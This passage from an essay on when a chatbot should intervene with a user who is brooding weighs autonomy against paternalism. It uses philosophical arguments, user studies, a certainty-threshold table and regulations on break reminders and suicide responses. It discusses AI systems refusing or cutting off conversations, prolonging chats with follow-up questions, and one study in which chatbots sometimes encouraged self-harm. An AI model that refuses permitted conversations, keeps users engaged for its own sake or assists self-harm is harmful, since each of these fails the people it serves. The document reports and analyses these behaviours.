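Arneson explains that on Feinberg's view, interfering would not be justified even if Colin would be grateful later. The justification has to come from what he wants now or has already agreed to. Young people who choose to smoke may know that older smokers tend to regret starting, but if they choose freely, their likely regret is no reason to overrule them.

Some users set their own limits in advance. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026), an analysis of Reddit discussions, quotes someone whose chats had begun to interfere with work. This person told the AI when it was time to get back to work and turned a favourite character into "a kind of accountability partner", and said this worked only because they had set the limits themselves.

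*The Agony of Opacity* (2025) proposes a more formal version, based on the advance directives that some people write for a mental health crisis. Users would describe the signs that they are in trouble and the help they would want, such as a reality check or a nudge to speak to someone they trust. Colin could write, "If I ask what's wrong with me three times in a week, point it out."

Colin might still change his mind and tell the assistant on Friday to ignore the instruction. Feinberg's theory allows people to bind their future selves within limits, so the earlier request has some weight. But Colin may know something on Friday that he didn't know when he wrote the instruction, such as what the panel said about him. We think the assistant should remind him of his earlier request and then do what he now asks.

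*I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (Liu and Ishfaq, 2026) reports interviews with 17 Americans aged 18 to 25, all with mild or moderate symptoms of anxiety or depression, about what they want from AI. Each participant chose two of four situations: telling someone close about their struggles, handling a conflict, learning to cope with emotions, and getting professional care. They then arranged cards to show what an AI should do and what it should leave to people.

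Several people wanted an AI that would sometimes step in. One liked the idea of a chatbot pointing out that he had been "thinking like this for a couple of times". Most wanted it to step back gradually as they learned to cope, and one compared this to taking the training wheels off a bicycle. Only one went further and suggested that it stop responding when a user keeps asking the same question.

Participants were less willing to let the AI draw conclusions for them. One objected to a chatbot calling something a "deal-breaker" and said, "let me decide that". Another wanted the chatbot to offer several interpretations or ask what she thought.

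These interviews suggest that some users would welcome an assistant that points out a pattern, but they provide little support for cutting people off. A sample of seventeen is too small to show how common these views are, and what someone wants in a calm interview may differ from what they would accept when upset late at night. The situation about learning to cope also described support intended to help people need AI less, which gave participants a reason to imagine the AI stepping back.

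The last premise, that no milder step would work, will almost always be false when a user is brooding, because the assistant can ask a question first. If Colin declines a suggestion, he may have understood it and disagreed, so his refusal doesn't show that he needs a stronger one.

### The case for leaving people alone

People are entitled to spend an evening thinking about their disappointments. Colin worked at the firm for eight years, and it would be strange if he got over losing the promotion within a few days. Feinberg wrote that a person's life "belongs to him and to no one else", and thought this was reason enough to let people make their own mistakes. Dworkin adds that being treated as an independent person may be part of someone's good, so an intervention could lower Colin's rumination score and still leave him worse off.

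Mistaking reflection for rumination can harm users as well as waste their time. If an assistant tells a widow that she seems stuck, it treats her grief as a symptom. If Colin's firm really does pass over people his age, suggesting he let the matter rest helps the firm. Many of the people most likely to receive such messages have good reason to be sad or angry.

Detection itself can be intrusive. Colin told the chatbot about an interview but did not ask it to assess his mind. Any good listener notices how someone sounds and responds to it, but a service that compares his messages over several weeks and stores the label "brooding" creates a record about his mental health. Those weeks of messages are also the best evidence for distinguishing him from Ruth, so a more accurate service would have to be more intrusive.

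Rules meant to protect users can increase this monitoring. A draft of China's rules on AI companions would have required companies to build systems that assess users' emotions, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. A Virginia bill, SB 796, would require operators to identify users who are becoming emotionally dependent, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS). One of Liu and Ishfaq's participants already hid the list of his past chats because he was afraid someone would see it.

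These objections are strong when an AI refuses to talk, but much weaker when it asks a question. Arneson argues that an interference can frustrate someone's interest in running their own life a great deal or hardly at all, and that it is "fanaticism" to protect a right whatever the consequences. A seat-belt law and a law dictating someone's religion both restrict people, but only the second would take control of a person's life. Similarly, asking Colin "Which moment do you most regret?" barely interferes with how he runs his life.

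### No reply is neutral

Leaving Colin alone is also hard, because the assistant has to say something. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein pointed out that students in a cafeteria tend to take the food at eye level, so whoever arranges the shelves influences what they eat, even without meaning to. Similarly, an assistant that agrees with Colin and asks for more detail encourages him to spend another half-hour on the same subject.

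*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) gives the example of a man who told his AI companion that he felt a bit down, described his feelings when it asked, and said that its words had helped. The conversation could have ended there, but the companion asked him to say more about how he was feeling now. Another participant said that hers "always followed up". JCOTS lists such questions among the ways chatbots prolong conversations, but notes that they can also help people find information they would otherwise have missed.

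This is a good reply to the view that sympathetic listening carries no risk, but it justifies only limited intervention. A cafeteria has to put some food at eye level, but it doesn't have to lock up the desserts. Similarly, the assistant has to end its reply with either a question or a statement, but it doesn't have to label Colin or refuse to talk to him.

Dworkin suggests that a nudge limits people's autonomy if they would reject it once they knew about it, and it would then stop working. The assistant could pass this test by explaining itself: "I'm asking about one moment because that can be easier to learn from than the whole interview." Colin can still answer or decline. Telling people about a nudge may not make it less effective. In a study of end-of-life care that Dworkin cites, a default option had just as much influence when researchers told people about it.

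### Six responses, from least to most intrusive

How sure the assistant needs to be depends on what a mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the user is brooding, b the benefit of responding correctly to someone who is, and c the cost of giving the same response to someone who isn't. On average, the response does more good than harm when:

p × b > (1 − p) × c, or equivalently p > c / (b + c)

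If a mistake does as much harm as a correct response does good, the assistant needs to be more than 50% sure before stepping in. The harm values in this table are assumptions, so their order matters more than the exact figures.

| Response | How far it overrides the user | Assumed cost of a mistake, if the benefit is 1 | Certainty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking what kind of help they want | Not at all | 0 | None |
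| Offering a choice | Hardly, though the assistant picks the options | 0.05 | 5% |
| Asking a concrete question | Slightly, by directing attention | 0.1 | 9% |
| Naming a pattern | Somewhat, by commenting on how they think | 0.5 | 33% |
| Suggesting a break | More, by implying they should stop | 1 | 50% |
| Ending or refusing the conversation | Almost completely | 10 | 91% |

If one user in ten is brooding, an assistant could use the first three responses with everyone who brings it a worry, without trying to detect brooding. The better of the two hypothetical detectors, whose flags were right 64% of the time, would be accurate enough to justify suggesting a break but not nearly accurate enough to justify a refusal. The formula includes only benefits and harms, so anyone who believes in a right to be left alone should require more certainty for the last three responses.

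An AI might ask what kind of help someone wants, for example, "Do you want to talk this through, or work out what to do next?" The evidence for asking is indirect. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, people's preferences affected how they rated an AI's support. But people don't always know what they need, and someone who believes that brooding brings insight will probably ask to talk it through. One of Liu and Ishfaq's participants also found it hard work to explain her needs, and said she had "had to train AI a lot".

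Offering a choice requires less of the user. The assistant might say, "We could look at the budget question, or leave the interview for tonight." This fits what Liu and Ishfaq's participants said about deciding for themselves, although no trial has tested it with people who are brooding. The assistant still influences the user's choice through which options it includes and how it describes them. Dworkin notes that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% survive it than if they hear that 10% die.

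Asking a concrete question has the best experimental support, which comes from research on processing mode, but most of that research tested short exercises rather than single questions in a chat. It is also easy to ask too many questions. In Menzel and colleagues' test of the breakup chatbot, users asked for shorter replies with fewer questions.

Naming a pattern is riskier, but the risk depends on the wording. The assistant needs only an accurate record to tell Colin, "You've asked what's wrong with you on all three nights this week," and he can check it. "You're ruminating" is a diagnosis and could easily be wrong. If the assistant described their patterns in the first way, Ruth could reply that she now has a plan, and the widow could reply that of course she writes about her husband. At least one of Liu and Ishfaq's participants wanted a chatbot to do this, but there is no evidence yet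 on whether it reduces brooding or just embarrasses people.

An assistant that suggests a break because it has detected brooding should be right more often than wrong. A timed reminder doesn't require detection, but it also interrupts people who are happily writing code.

Ending the conversation has the least support. It would be reasonable to offer a setting for this to the one participant who wanted a chatbot to stop answering repeated questions, since she would have agreed to it. If it were imposed on everyone, it would probably hurt some people and be easy for others to get around. Colin, for example, could take the same question to another chatbot within a minute.

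### Break reminders, company policies and laws

OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT in August 2025. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (OpenAI, 2025) shows one that reads, "You've been chatting a while — is this a good time for a break?" Its two buttons are "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", so neither plainly means "stop". OpenAI also said that ChatGPT should help people think through big personal decisions without deciding for them.

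According to MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, safety researchers had already suggested reminders after OpenAI's study with MIT, but some people at the company thought the study was too small and poorly designed. OpenAI took up the suggestion only months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.

JCOTS counted 16 US states that had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026. The California Legislature's *CA SB243*, a model for several other states' proposals, requires companion chatbots to remind users known to be minors to take a break. The KIDS Act, a federal bill with similar reminders for minors, had passed the House of Representatives by August but had not become law.

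China's rules took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services that offer ongoing emotional interaction and exclude others, such as work assistants and question-answering tools (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026). It isn't obvious which group a general chatbot belongs to when someone like Colin uses it to talk about his feelings. The rules also ban "excessively" catering to users and making them emotionally dependent (Economic Information Daily, *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect*, 2026).

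| Where | Who gets a break or usage reminder | When |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Any user | During long sessions |
| California | Users known to be minors | At least every three hours |
| China | Users who show signs of excessive dependence | Every two hours of continuous use |
| Virginia (JCOTS's recommendation) | Every user | Every two hours |

None of these reminders is well suited to brooding. Colin's messages take a few minutes each night, so he would never see one. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, suggests that how often people turn to chatbots and how their use changes over time may also indicate dependence better than session length does.

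No published trial appears to have tested whether break reminders in chatbots reduce brooding, or even get people to stop chatting. OpenAI's announcement gives no results, and JCOTS recommends reminders while acknowledging that lawmakers are working with "untested policy solutions". A company could easily measure the effect by showing reminders to a random half of its users, then comparing how soon people in each group stopped, how they slept and whether they came back with the same worry.

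Researchers have raised more specific doubts about reminding users that a chatbot is not human. California's notice for minors combines this reminder with one to take a break. In a 2026 opinion paper, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that reminding users they aren't talking to a human could do harm. The Independent quotes Laestadius as saying that the evidence "does not currently support" the idea that such reminders prevent attachment. People may confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them.

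UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say* adds that a reminder could increase the distress of someone who is already lonely. WUWM reports that it could also encourage users to reveal more, although what they tell a chatbot lacks the legal protection of a conversation with a doctor or lawyer. These are arguments rather than trial results, and they don't apply directly to a message that only suggests a break. They do show how a harmless-looking notice could have unintended effects.

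Other measures would give users more control without judging how they think. JCOTS recommends that chatbots show users a summary of their use after each session, make it easy to leave, and ask follow-up questions only if users have turned that feature on. Keeping follow-up questions off by default would remove one way a chatbot might keep Colin talking, and he could change the setting whenever he liked.

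### When someone may be suicidal

Stepping in is easier to justify if Colin writes that he doesn't want to be alive. On Feinberg's view, others would be bound to respect a choice to die only if it were highly voluntary, because death is irreversible. Dworkin also suggests that because we all know we could become depressed, we would agree in advance to brief interventions that stop us from killing ourselves while someone finds out what is wrong.

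The formula gives a similar answer. If reaching someone in danger does 100 times as much good as an unnecessary question does harm, the assistant should ask once the probability of danger reaches about 1%. It should also ask when a user sounds calm and analytical, since reflection has been linked to suicidal thoughts too.

California requires companion chatbots to refer users of any age to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts. Operators must use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", which the law firm ZwillGen takes to mean simple keyword filters won't be enough. China's rules go further by requiring providers to produce calming content and encourage users to seek help when they show extreme emotions. When a life is at risk, the provider must contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

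A low threshold makes sense for asking about suicide and offering a crisis line. Contacting other people is a much greater intrusion and needs stronger evidence. The Virginia bill would have operators try to notify emergency services within 24 hours if a user showed signs of a mental health crisis. If an operator interpreted those signs broadly, the police might visit a widow who had written that she couldn't go on without her husband.

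Chatbots have often intervened too little rather than too much. JCOTS describes a study of chat logs from 19 people who said that long-term chatbot use had seriously harmed them. When users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm only 56% of the time, and in almost 10% of cases they encouraged or assisted it. The researchers chose these people because they reported harm, so the figures don't describe ordinary use.

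The way a chatbot responds also matters. One Reddit user quoted by Huang and colleagues had been crying to an AI character during a depressive episode when it switched to generic crisis messages, which felt impersonal and "made things worse". Another had been arguing with a character designed to be hostile, and felt it showed some concern when it broke character and tried to talk them out of suicide. Two posts can't establish what works, but they suggest that an assistant should give a crisis number and keep talking with the user.
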